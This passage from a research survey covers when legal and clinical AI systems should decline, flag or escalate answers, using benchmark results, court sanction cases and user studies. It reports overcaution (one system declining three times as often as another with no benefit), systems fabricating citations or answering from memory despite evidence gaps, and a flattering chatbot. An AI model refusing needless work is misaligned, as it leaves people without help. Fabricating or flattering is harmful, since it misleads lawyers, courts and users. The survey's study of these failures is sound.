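*VLAIR* (2025), by the AI testing company Vals AI, gives a more favourable picture of later products. The company put 200 American legal research questions to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss supplied the questions and model answers. Lawyers from another American firm answered the same questions and could use any research tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them.

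Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited authorities for 40%, and clarity and form for 10%. The four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal products scored 78–81% and ChatGPT scored 80%. On the quality of cited authorities, the legal products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT.

These percentages aren't comparable with the Stanford ones. Vals gave partial credit, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that one answer in five was wrong. Its questions also represented everyday work rather than known weak points.

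The products rarely reported that they lacked sources. Alexi did so on 2 questions, and Midpage and ChatGPT on 8 each. Technical problems kept Counsel Stack from responding to 4 questions and Midpage to 3. Even if every report of missing sources had scored zero, this would have lowered a product's accuracy by at most 4 points, while accuracy was about 20 points below a perfect score. Most of the shortfall therefore came from questions that the products answered without reporting missing sources.

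When the products did report a gap, some explained why the available sources didn't support an answer, while ChatGPT tended to say that it couldn't find a particular judgment or law and then answer from memory anyway. Graders gave some of these responses partial credit. If the warning is specific, it serves as a flag and could help a lawyer who goes on to find the missing judgment. But partial credit with no deduction for errors again rewards guessing.

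Vals told each product which jurisdiction to search, because some products have jurisdiction filters. This also made gaps easier to avoid. Each product received a single prompt, so it could not ask a clarifying question. The 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction were harder for everyone but ChatGPT, with scores 14 points lower on average. On the only question that called for a survey of all 50 states, Alexi summarised a secondary source that left out some states, which a coverage report would have listed.

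One question named the wrong jurisdiction by mistake, which made it a small test of whether the products and the lawyers would notice the error. Three of the four products, and the lawyers, pointed it out and answered under the correct law. No one else caught the mistake until grading was nearly over, and Vals then dropped the question from the results.

The lawyers' score also matters for escalation, because whether to defer to an expert depends on how often the expert is right. The products outscored the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by 31 points on average, so a reviewer picked at random may be no more reliable than the system. But the lawyers had fewer scores of zero and did better on four of the ten question types, which Vals attributes to context, judgement and work across several jurisdictions. Their answers were shorter, and they lost marks for leaving out parts of the model answer.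 A firm should compare its reviewers with the system on the questions the system would escalate, where the system is likely to be weakest.

Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part in the Vals legal research study. Vals invited the most widely used research vendors and allowed any participant to withdraw before publication. Some vendors, which Vals doesn't name, had signed up for legal research in an earlier round but opted out once it became a separate study. The published scores therefore come only from companies that agreed to take part and did not withdraw, and Vals discloses that at least one of them is its customer. Vals collected the answers in July 2025, so they are more than a year old.

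### Eight prototypes, by question and by user

Researchers who build their own systems avoid the problem of consent. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) analyses eight prototypes, each pairing one of two retrievers with one of four generators. The retrievers were BM25, which ranks passages by shared keywords, and E5, which uses embeddings. The generators were GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B. The systems answered 149 questions in English on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and 168 in French on Luxembourg's civil code.

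The analysis splits each answer into separately checkable claims and counts the answer as hallucinated if any claim is unsupported or contradicted. The best system overall, GPT-5 with keyword search, hallucinated in 20.1% of its GDPR answers and 8.3% of its civil code answers. The worst rates were 48.3% and 45.8%, both from systems using Llama.

Most of the faulty answers had only one bad claim. GPT-5 with keyword search gave 14 faulty answers on the civil code, and 11 of them had a single unsupported claim. A system that could find that claim might remove or flag it and keep the rest, so the user would lose much less than if the system declined the whole question. This only works if the rest of the answer doesn't depend on that claim.

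Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims as hallucinations. This rate should never be higher than the ordinary rate, but it is for half of the systems tested on the civil code. For GPT-5 with keyword search, the ordinary rate is 8.3% and the stricter rate is 16.6%. The two rates probably come from comparing the claims with different reference texts, so the difference between them doesn't show how many claims were merely unsupported.

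Questions with false premises also led to errors. One was about how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it doesn't, and many systems answered as if it did. The main set has only 13 such questions, but a legal expert wrote 142 more questions to check the results. Das and colleagues ran six of the eight systems on them. On the GDPR, all six hallucinated more often on false-premise questions than on general research, with rates from 11.5% to 53.9%, and four of the six did so on the civil code.

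Questions with false premises are difficult for an evidence check because the system should correct the premise rather than answer as asked or refuse. Suppose a question assumes that a regulation on assessments requires a registry, when it does not. The search will find many passages about assessments and none about a registry. A system that treats this as missing evidence will decline to answer, even if it has the complete regulation and the correct answer is that the regulation contains no such requirement. To give that answer safely, the system needs an inventory showing that it holds the whole regulation.

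The benchmark sorts questions by who would plausibly ask them, and the paper concludes that those likely to come from people without legal expertise are particularly challenging. The table gives the share of civil code answers that contain a hallucination for five of the systems.

| System | Legal experts | Civil officers | Citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, Llama 3.1 8B | 26.2% | 72.4% | 80.0% |
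| Keyword search, Mixtral 8x7B | 20.4% | 75.9% | 71.4% |
| Keyword search, GPT-5 | 11.7% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Embedding search, Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9% | 31.0% | 22.9% |
| Embedding search, GPT-5 | 31.1% | 6.9% | 5.7% |

Citizens' questions were much harder than experts' questions for the two weaker generators with keyword search, but easier for the other three. Across both collections and all eight systems, hallucination rates were lower for citizens' questions in 12 of 16 comparisons. The paper's conclusion therefore seems to hold only for some combinations. One possible reason is that citizens use everyday words that a keyword search can't match to the code, and a weak generator then invents what is missing. With a better retriever or generator, citizens' questions may be easier because most of them ask for a fact. There are only 55 citizens' questions in total, so these results give a firm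 a reason to test with its own clients' wording but support little else.

None of these figures measure abstention. A reply that declined to answer and made no claims about the law would presumably count as free of hallucinations, so a system could get a perfect score by refusing every question.

### Three commercial systems and 18 accidental gaps

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* measures abstention directly in three commercial systems that any firm can load with its own documents. One is from OpenAI, one from Google, and one from CustomGPT.ai, which employs all three of the paper's authors. They disclosed this, hid the systems' names from the AI models that graded the answers, and released their logs. Their company's product doesn't come first in the main ranking.

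The researchers took 1,000 general-knowledge questions, collected one web page for each, and loaded all the pages into every system. They then found that 18 of the pages didn't contain the answer. They kept these unplanned gaps to test whether a system declines when its collection can't support an answer. They asked each system every question three times.

| System | Declined | Right when it answered | Answered despite a gap | Declined although the collection held the answer |
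|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% | about 2% |
| Google Gemini | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% | under 0.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% | about 10% |

The last column comes from the published counts. The three systems were about equally accurate on the questions they answered, but Gemini answered 53 of the 54 gap trials, while the other two declined most of theirs. A buyer who looked only at accuracy among answered questions would miss this. OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai differed by only one question in 18 on the gaps, which is too small to be evidence of a real difference.

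CustomGPT.ai's system declined to answer more than three times as often as OpenAI's, with no detectable benefit. Most of the questions it declined had answers in the collection, and the answers it did give were no more accurate than OpenAI's. In 89% of the refusals where the collection held the answer, its search had returned no citations, so declining was reasonable and the retriever is what needs fixing. As with the Stanford products, a high rate of declining was a poor guide to the quality of the remaining answers.

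Gemini was right on 33 of the 53 gap trials that it answered instead of declining, presumably from memory. The other 38% of those answers were wrong, compared with 3% of all its answers. The gap questions made up less than 2% of the test but accounted for more than a fifth of Gemini's wrong answers. The researchers suggest that a system that doesn't decline would invent answers about private documents, which its memory doesn't cover, but they didn't test this.

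Wrong answers often came with citations, too. Outside the gaps, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources, and all of Gemini's wrong answers came with retrieved text.

The main ranking gives one point for a correct answer and deducts four for a wrong one, which matches the 20-to-4 penalties used above. OpenAI scored 0.862, Gemini 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai 0.767. With a penalty of nine points, CustomGPT.ai overtakes Gemini, by 0.645 to 0.588. This reversal occurs only because the paper counts even correct answers to gap questions as errors. If correct answers from memory had counted as correct, Gemini would have stayed ahead, by about 0.70 to 0.67. The rule may suit legal work, but here it also favours CustomGPT.ai, which employs the researchers.

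The instructions also differed. OpenAI's and Google's systems were explicitly told to decline if the collection lacked the answer. CustomGPT.ai's system was not, because its platform doesn't accept such instructions with each question. This makes its caution more notable and Google's result worse. However, Google's system ran on a fast, inexpensive Gemini model at its lowest reasoning setting, and a stronger model might have followed the instruction.

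### Which errors reach the courts

Product tests use questions with known answers, while court records show what happened when people relied on false answers. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, has collected such cases since April 2023. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. He also includes some cases where a court discussed AI use without confirming it. In June 2026 he had about 1,600 cases from 35 countries, 1,116 of them American, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). By late October, a public database, presumably the same one, held more than 2,000 decisions, according to Ott's *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* (2026).

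Counts of AI hallucination cases depend on the criteria for inclusion. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October by including suspected ones, while Charlotin's database had 59 in June.

The trend in court cases is unclear. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 cases in American courts in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true if cases peaked in the first quarter. The number may have fallen because lawyers are checking more or because judges have stopped writing about every instance. Recent cases may also take time to reach a database that relies on volunteers to report them.

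None of these numbers is an error rate. A false citation appears in the database only if a tool produces it, the filer misses it, an opponent or judge notices it, and the court mentions it in a decision. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no errors, or how many contained errors that no one noticed.

For the same reason, the record can't be used to rank tools. Most of the filers had used general chatbots, especially ChatGPT. The Straits Times adds that specialised legal tools seem more reliable but not immune. Suppose that people prepare 1,000 filings with a chatbot and 100 with a legal product, that each tool puts a false citation into 10% of them, and that filers catch 80% of the faulty filings. The courts would then see 20 faulty filings from the chatbot and 2 from the legal product, although the tools are equally unreliable. The people using each kind of tool also differ.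 LawDistrict, a company whose analysis Legal Reader describes, found that 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves, who are less likely to have a legal database in which to check a citation.

These records contain almost no evidence about abstention. If a system declines to answer and the lawyer finds the right case elsewhere, a court has no reason to write about it. The database also wouldn't include someone who missed a deadline because a system refused to help. The cases show that false citations do damage, but they can't show whether abstention would prevent it or what problems abstention would cause.

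Of the 3,609 errors LawDistrict classified, 53% were invented cases, 26% were real cases that the filing misdescribed, and 20% were false quotations. Misdescribed cases are probably undercounted because they take longer to find than invented ones. Courts may also disregard them when setting a penalty. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), a federal magistrate judge fined a lawyer $2,500 for fabricated citations. He expressly didn't count citations to real cases on the right topic whose holdings the lawyer had completely mischaracterised, though he called them grossly misleading.

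A move from chatbots to retrieval-based systems could reduce the number of court cases over AI errors, both because retrieval should make invented citations rarer and because the remaining errors are harder to spot.

A proposed rule in New York would make it easier to spot citations that don't support their claims. An advisory council for the state's Commercial Division, which hears business disputes, wants every filing there to give the exact page that supports each point. Mondaq's *The Pinpoint Citation That Wasn’t There* gives the example of *Sharei Torah v. Hendel*, in which a defendant cited page 143 of a real Supreme Court decision for the claim that state proceedings are void after a case moves to federal court. The judge checked the page and found no such statement. The defendant denied using AI. Retrieval-based systems could supply page numbers automatically if they store them with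 each passage. If a system can't find a page that supports a sentence, that is also a good reason to withhold or flag the sentence.

### Sanctions and the duty to verify

Judges have responded to similar errors very differently. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, decided in Brooklyn on October 2, 2026, a defence lawyer had cited a nonexistent case, "A.M. v. City of New York, 2022 WL 17543173". He admitted using an AI tool to find cases and filing them without checking. Judge Margo Brodie held that he had violated Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which a lawyer who signs a filing vouches for its legal basis. She imposed no sanction. A magistrate judge had already chosen to warn him instead, and Brodie could overturn that choice only if it was clearly wrong.

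The fictitious citation has the form of a Westlaw number, but that doesn't show that a Westlaw product invented it. Legal citations follow fixed patterns, as Charlotin told the AFP news agency, so any chatbot can produce a convincing one. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026), a law firm's account of the ruling, doesn't identify the tool. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a similar uncertainty in the *Cassata* litigation. A junior lawyer there filed an AI-generated argument without checking it, and her supervisor believed that the firm had recently obtained an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw. His belief doesn't establish which tool she used, but it suggests that a supervisor may worry less about an answer he thinks came from a trusted brand.

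The harshest outcome came in the *Flycatcher* trademark case in Manhattan. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief didn't exist. The lawyer then filed two more documents with false citations, one of them in reply to the court's order to explain the first filing. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, and in October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

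One lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. A Louisiana lawyer made much the same mistake. After a clerk found fabricated quotations in his draft, he asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. Both lawyers used AI to check AI output, which had some success in experiments when the second model was given the source text or could search for it. A chatbot that only rereads a draft may have neither the source text nor a way to search for it.

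A firm that bases its penalties for wrong answers on the fines published in these cases would set them far too low. LawDistrict put the recorded fines at just over $1.15 million in total, which would average about $1,000 for each of the roughly 1,100 American cases from 2025 and the first half of 2026. Fines leave out other losses, such as the *Flycatcher* client's lost lawsuit and the damage to the lawyer's reputation.

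Lawyers have a duty to verify whatever tool they use. Brodie wrote that Rule 11 requires lawyers to read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that those authorities exist and are valid. Magesh and colleagues cite the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some version. Rule 1.1 requires competence, and Rule 5.3 requires reasonable efforts to supervise people who aren't lawyers, which commentators have extended to software. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* argues that lawyers must also check their opponents' citations and report serious misconduct.

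A product can speed up this checking but can't replace it, so a lawyer who receives an answer marked as fully supported still has to read the cases. Magesh and colleagues saw a dilemma here, because checking every proposition by hand uses up the time the product was supposed to save, while skipping the check breaches the lawyer's duties. A coverage report could help by showing what to check first, such as an authority whose status is unknown. Whether a duty to check everything makes abstention redundant depends on how well people check in practice, and the lawyers in these cases didn't check at all.

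## Studies of people who receive flags and referrals

People check less when a system gives them an answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave medical questions to 404 paid online volunteers, who could use any source they liked. Those without an AI system relied on their own internet search for an estimated 92.9% of questions, compared with 19.1% for those who saw a system's plain answers. Some people read the sources the system linked to instead, but the groups with a system reported using the links for 64–72% of questions and clicked one for only 31–35%. One participant assumed that an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it.

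### Hedged answers

The experiment was designed mainly to test hedges. All participants answered the same eight yes-or-no questions. The system's answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, with four right and four wrong. One group saw the answers unchanged. In two other groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers opened with a hedge. The hedge was either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

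First-person hedges raised people's accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, an increase that could be due to chance. People with no system scored 74.2%, but the system in the study was wrong half the time, and few real systems are wrong that often. The table gives the share of questions people answered correctly when the system was right and when it was wrong.

| What people saw | System right | System wrong |
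|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |

People still accepted about half of the wrong answers that included a hedge. In the earlier worked example, flagging had the lowest expected loss when the chance of error was between about 7% and 50%, but that assumed readers miss only 30% of errors. If they miss half, the range shrinks to 10–30%.

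In the table, people with no system did better than people who saw a hedged wrong answer, and worse than people who saw a hedged right one. The volunteers would probably have done better with no answer than with a hedged one if the system's chance of error was above about 47% with the first-person hedge, or about 24% with the impersonal one. This rough comparison relies on an exploratory analysis, and the people without a system didn't know that one existed. A later experiment found that clinicians who knew a system had declined to answer behaved differently.

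First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. Average willingness was 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges, 3.25 with plain answers and 3.36 with impersonal hedges. A vendor may therefore have a commercial reason to choose the less effective wording.

### Words and percentages

Small changes in wording can have a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an experiment with trivia questions, people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's". They relied less on answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" (52%) than on those that began "I would answer it's" (68%), although the first phrase sounds confident. A firm can't safely guess how readers will take a phrase, so it has to test the wording on them.

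People disagree about what confidence percentages mean, even though the numbers look exact. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users about confidence scores. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was accurate, and some as the share that came from the cited source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

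Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers came with a confidence label or percentage, some with source icons, and some with neither. These additions changed people's trust only slightly, and the effect vanished once people learned whether the answer was right. Before they learned this, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 on average and wrong answers at 3.63, even though the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Participants rated a screenshot and did not have to act on the answer.

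### General disclaimers and specific flags

General disclaimers seem to do little. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people rated the influence of a disclaimer at the top of an AI answer at 3.11, compared with 3.12 in the group that saw no disclaimer. One participant felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a more favourable result. They gave 400 online volunteers two hard questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) and asked them to count the contents of jars in two photographs. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. One version ended every piece of advice with the same reminder to verify it, and another showed the words with the lowest model confidence in red.

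The reminder was the only change that improved the balance between accepting good advice and accepting bad advice, and it did so only on the LSAT questions. None of the changes significantly improved final accuracy. Across all versions, people answered 46.1% of the LSAT questions correctly after seeing the advice. They could have reached 62.1% by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the advice. Half the participants finished in under ten minutes, so they had little time to start ignoring the reminder, and Bo and colleagues doubt that its effect would last.

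More detail about uncertainty can make people check less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this on 192 online volunteers with degrees but no medical jobs. Colouring uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, by about as much for wrong answers as for right ones. When people saw a diagram that scored each step of the reasoning, they clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%. Neither display improved accuracy, which was between 61.7% and 65.7% in every group. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere.

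These results are stronger evidence against coloured words than against specific flags. The colours show the model's confidence in each word, which is a poor guide to whether the evidence supports the claim. When a generator copies "30 days" from the wrong rule, its confidence in both words may be close to 100%. A flag that names a missing fact, like the earlier one about a motion for a new trial, doesn't depend on that confidence. However, no experiment seems to have compared such a flag with a general disclaimer.

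In the nearest comparison, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. A label identifying it only as AI had no detectable effect on how people saw it. Labels describing the flattery made it seem less objective but had limited effect on how much its advice swayed them. Readers may therefore believe a specific warning without acting on it, which is a reason to include an action in the flag, such as checking a particular title of the code.

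### Automation bias among clinicians

Most of these participants were members of the public with little at stake, so professionals might check more carefully. But clinicians also show automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard contradictory information. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

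The miss rate was lower in a study that *Black Box Warning* cites, where clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. The worked example's rates of 30% and 70% both fall between the rates in these two studies, so a firm would have to measure its own rate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, adds that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to check. That is discouraging for law, because checking a holding requires reading the case.

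Clinicians don't always follow a model's advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics. The researchers could not tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't, which suggests that the physicians weren't copying its assessments. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians apparently ignored much sound advice, and more warnings could lead them to ignore more of it.

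### When a model defers to clinicians

Simulations of deferral usually assume that people decide a referred case as they would without the system. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. They read real cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of the three.

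Each clinician did three cases alone and then six with an AI model that scored each condition. The model showed 125 clinicians every score. For the other 134, it hid the wrong ones and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, so the model deferred on every wrong prediction. They also hid a few correct predictions for realism, but no real system would choose what to hide this accurately. The table covers only the conditions with a wrong or hidden prediction.

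| | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without need | Left untreated despite need |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions hidden, with message | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Deferral eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but did not reduce the extra missed treatments. The gap between 55% and 62% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took the deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or that the scores still on display drew their attention. Missed treatments rose even though every clinician in that group had to confirm beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

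A partial legal answer could mislead in the same way. If a system gives State A's general rule on non-competes but defers on whether nurses have a special rule, the lawyer may conclude that they probably don't. The message should therefore include the reason for deferring, as the message in the non-compete example does.

The result also affects the escalation threshold, which depends on how often the reviewer is wrong. The clinicians were wrong 38% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time after a deferral. With the earlier penalties of 20 for an error and 4 for declining, that difference would raise the threshold for escalating from 58% to 65%. A firm that estimates its reviewers' error rate from their ordinary work may therefore escalate too often.

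Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. Experience with these tools may explain the difference, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so the cause is uncertain.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that, in a wildlife conservation task, telling people the system had deferred and showing them its prediction had separate effects on their accuracy. A firm should therefore test its referral message with and without the draft answer.

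### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue, which Bo and colleagues call alarm fatigue, occurs when people learn to ignore warnings because so many prove unfounded. The experiments on hedges, coloured words and deferral each took place in a single session, so they can't show how quickly alert fatigue sets in. False alerts can also do harm when people follow them. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which erroneous alerts from prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall.

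Even a well-designed policy flags many correct answers. If flagged answers have an average 20% chance of error, four out of five are correct. Readers who notice this may check less. With the losses in the worked example, if the share of errors they miss rises from 30% to 70%, the expected loss from such a flag rises from 2.2 to 3.8. Answering without a flag or escalating would each have an expected loss of 4, so fatigue would remove nearly all the benefit of flagging.

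### Trials with law students

There is much less evidence on lawyers. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran the first randomised trial of AI assistance in legal analysis, with law students. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. In a later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, 127 students each did two tasks without AI, two with Vincent AI, a retrieval-based tool, and two with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, according to the University of Michigan's law school magazine (Law Quadrangle, 2025). Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work.

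vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release from the company that sells Vincent AI, adds that the students' work contained fewer hallucinations with Vincent AI than with o1-preview, and fewer even than without AI. This doesn't reveal whether the tool seldom made errors or the students caught them.

Neither trial varied whether the tool declined to answer or flagged its answers. No published experiment appears to have tested how practising lawyers respond to abstention, so any prediction about them has to rely on studies of clinicians, students and online volunteers.

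### Whether the duty to verify makes abstention redundant

Lawyers must verify what they file, but a report of what the collection lacks is useful even to a lawyer who checks everything. A lawyer who reads every cited authority will catch an invented case or a misdescribed holding with or without a flag, but may not discover that an authority is missing. For example, a lawyer could confirm that *Harlow v. Penn* is real and says what the system claims, and still not learn that State A has a separate statute on nurses.

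In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, only 14 said that they always verified the answers. The practical argument for flags is that they help people direct their limited attention where it matters, and Kim and colleagues' volunteers responded this way. When an answer included a first-person hedge, the share who said they had done their own search rose from 23.0% to 34.1%, and the share who relied on the system's answer fell from 73.2% to 57.4%.

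The danger of flagging some answers is that people check the others less. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said that if an AI were very confident, she would assume it had already verified the answer and wouldn't do so herself. Kim and colleagues' results don't show this effect, however. People corrected 43.6% of the unhedged wrong answers in the first-person group and 32.8% in the impersonal group, compared with 33.0% where no answer had a hedge. But the hedges were random and the session was short, so people had no reason to treat an unhedged answer as safe, whereas a lawyer who had used a system with accurate flags for a year would have much more reason to do so.

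How much this matters depends on the share of wrong answers that the system flags. Suppose that readers would catch 33% of all errors without flags, and that with flags they catch half of the flagged errors. If the system flags 60% of its wrong answers, readers catch more errors overall than they would without flags, as long as they catch more than about 8% of the unflagged ones. If it flags only 20%, they need to catch more than about 29% of the unflagged ones.

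## What declining costs to build and run

A firm that adds abstention has to build the parts that detect gaps, run them on every question, and pay people to handle the questions that the system escalates. It also loses some answers that the system would have got right. Researchers have measured the running costs fairly well, and they are usually small. Human review is probably the largest cost, but there are hardly any measurements of it from working systems.

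### Building the checks

Most of the cost of building comes from work on documents and test questions. The collection needs an inventory, separate dates for validity and application, and a link to a citator. A firm that subscribes to a commercial legal database gets some of this from the publisher but has to do the work itself for its own memos and contracts.

Labelled examples are the other large expense. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system for discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side hands over relevant documents. The system identifies privileged documents, which the client may withhold. One of its checks, which tests whether the system has the tools to carry out a request, needed 2,400 labelled examples for training and another 200 to set its threshold. Two attorneys also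 labelled the 5,000 synthetic documents used in the test.

A firm could buy a ready-made check, but it would still need its own test questions, including some that its sources are known not to answer. About 300 correct answers in a row would support a claim that the error rate is at most 1%. If a lawyer took 20 minutes to write and verify each question, 300 questions would take 100 hours.

### Extra model calls and delay

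A small evidence check like RINSE adds a fraction of a second, and a decision model costs a few cents per 1,000 questions. Calling a large model many times takes longer and costs more. Sinha and colleagues' system classifies each document ten times to see how much the results disagree, and uses 20 trial runs to judge whether a reasoning step is making progress. This took an average of 14.2 seconds per document with the calls running in parallel, and would take 290–340 seconds if they ran one after another.

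A slow review step may also add little accuracy. In *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026), a security system sent 31.1% of 12,439 cases to a language model for review. The average cost per case roughly doubled, and the average delay rose from 0.1 to 6.6 seconds. The system's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by only 0.004.

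*Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) gives a condition for when a cheap screening model saves money. Let π be the share of outputs that contain an error, r the share of those that the screen catches, and f the share of good outputs that it forwards by mistake. The screen then forwards this share of all outputs to a larger model:

πr + (1 − π)f

If 10% of outputs contain errors and the screen catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the good ones, it forwards 17% of all outputs to the larger model. This saves money over forwarding everything if a screening call costs less than 83% of a call to the larger model, a condition decision models easily meet. But the saving doesn't account for the errors the screen misses, which in this example are 2% of all outputs.

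### READY and the cheapest acceptable amount of review

When the reviewer is a person, the cost per case is much higher, so it matters more how many cases the system forwards. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, offer a method for keeping that number as low as a firm's reliability target allows. Their framework, READY, comes from the AI company Scale AI and works as follows for a system that finishes its answer before deciding whether to escalate:

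1. Run the system on cases with known answers, and record its confidence and whether each answer was right.
2. Using half of the cases, calculate how reliable and how costly the system and its reviewers would be together at each possible threshold.
3. Choose the cheapest threshold that meets the target with a margin to spare.
4. Fix that threshold and test it on the other half. The policy qualifies only if a 95% lower confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target.

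If c is the share of answers that the firm accepts without review, a the share of those that are right, and h the reviewers' success rate, then

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

cost per case = running cost + (1 − c) × cost of a review.

READY includes the reviewer's result because an escalated case still needs an answer. A firm that measured only the answers it accepted could report high reliability while its reviewers got most of the hard cases wrong. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) makes the same point.

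Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audits. One audit question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The systems searched the patient's record, gave a verdict and stated their confidence. The target was 76% reliability. No clinicians took part in the reviews. READY instead assumed they would be right 90% of the time. The table shows six of the systems.

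| System | Right without review | Sent to review | Reliability with review | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence values were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The difference was 96 reviews per 1,000 cases, or 32 hours at an assumed 20 minutes each. GLM-5.2 needed the least review but did not qualify because its lower bound was below 76%. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different confidence values across all its cases, and no threshold between them met the target, so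 every case went to a person.

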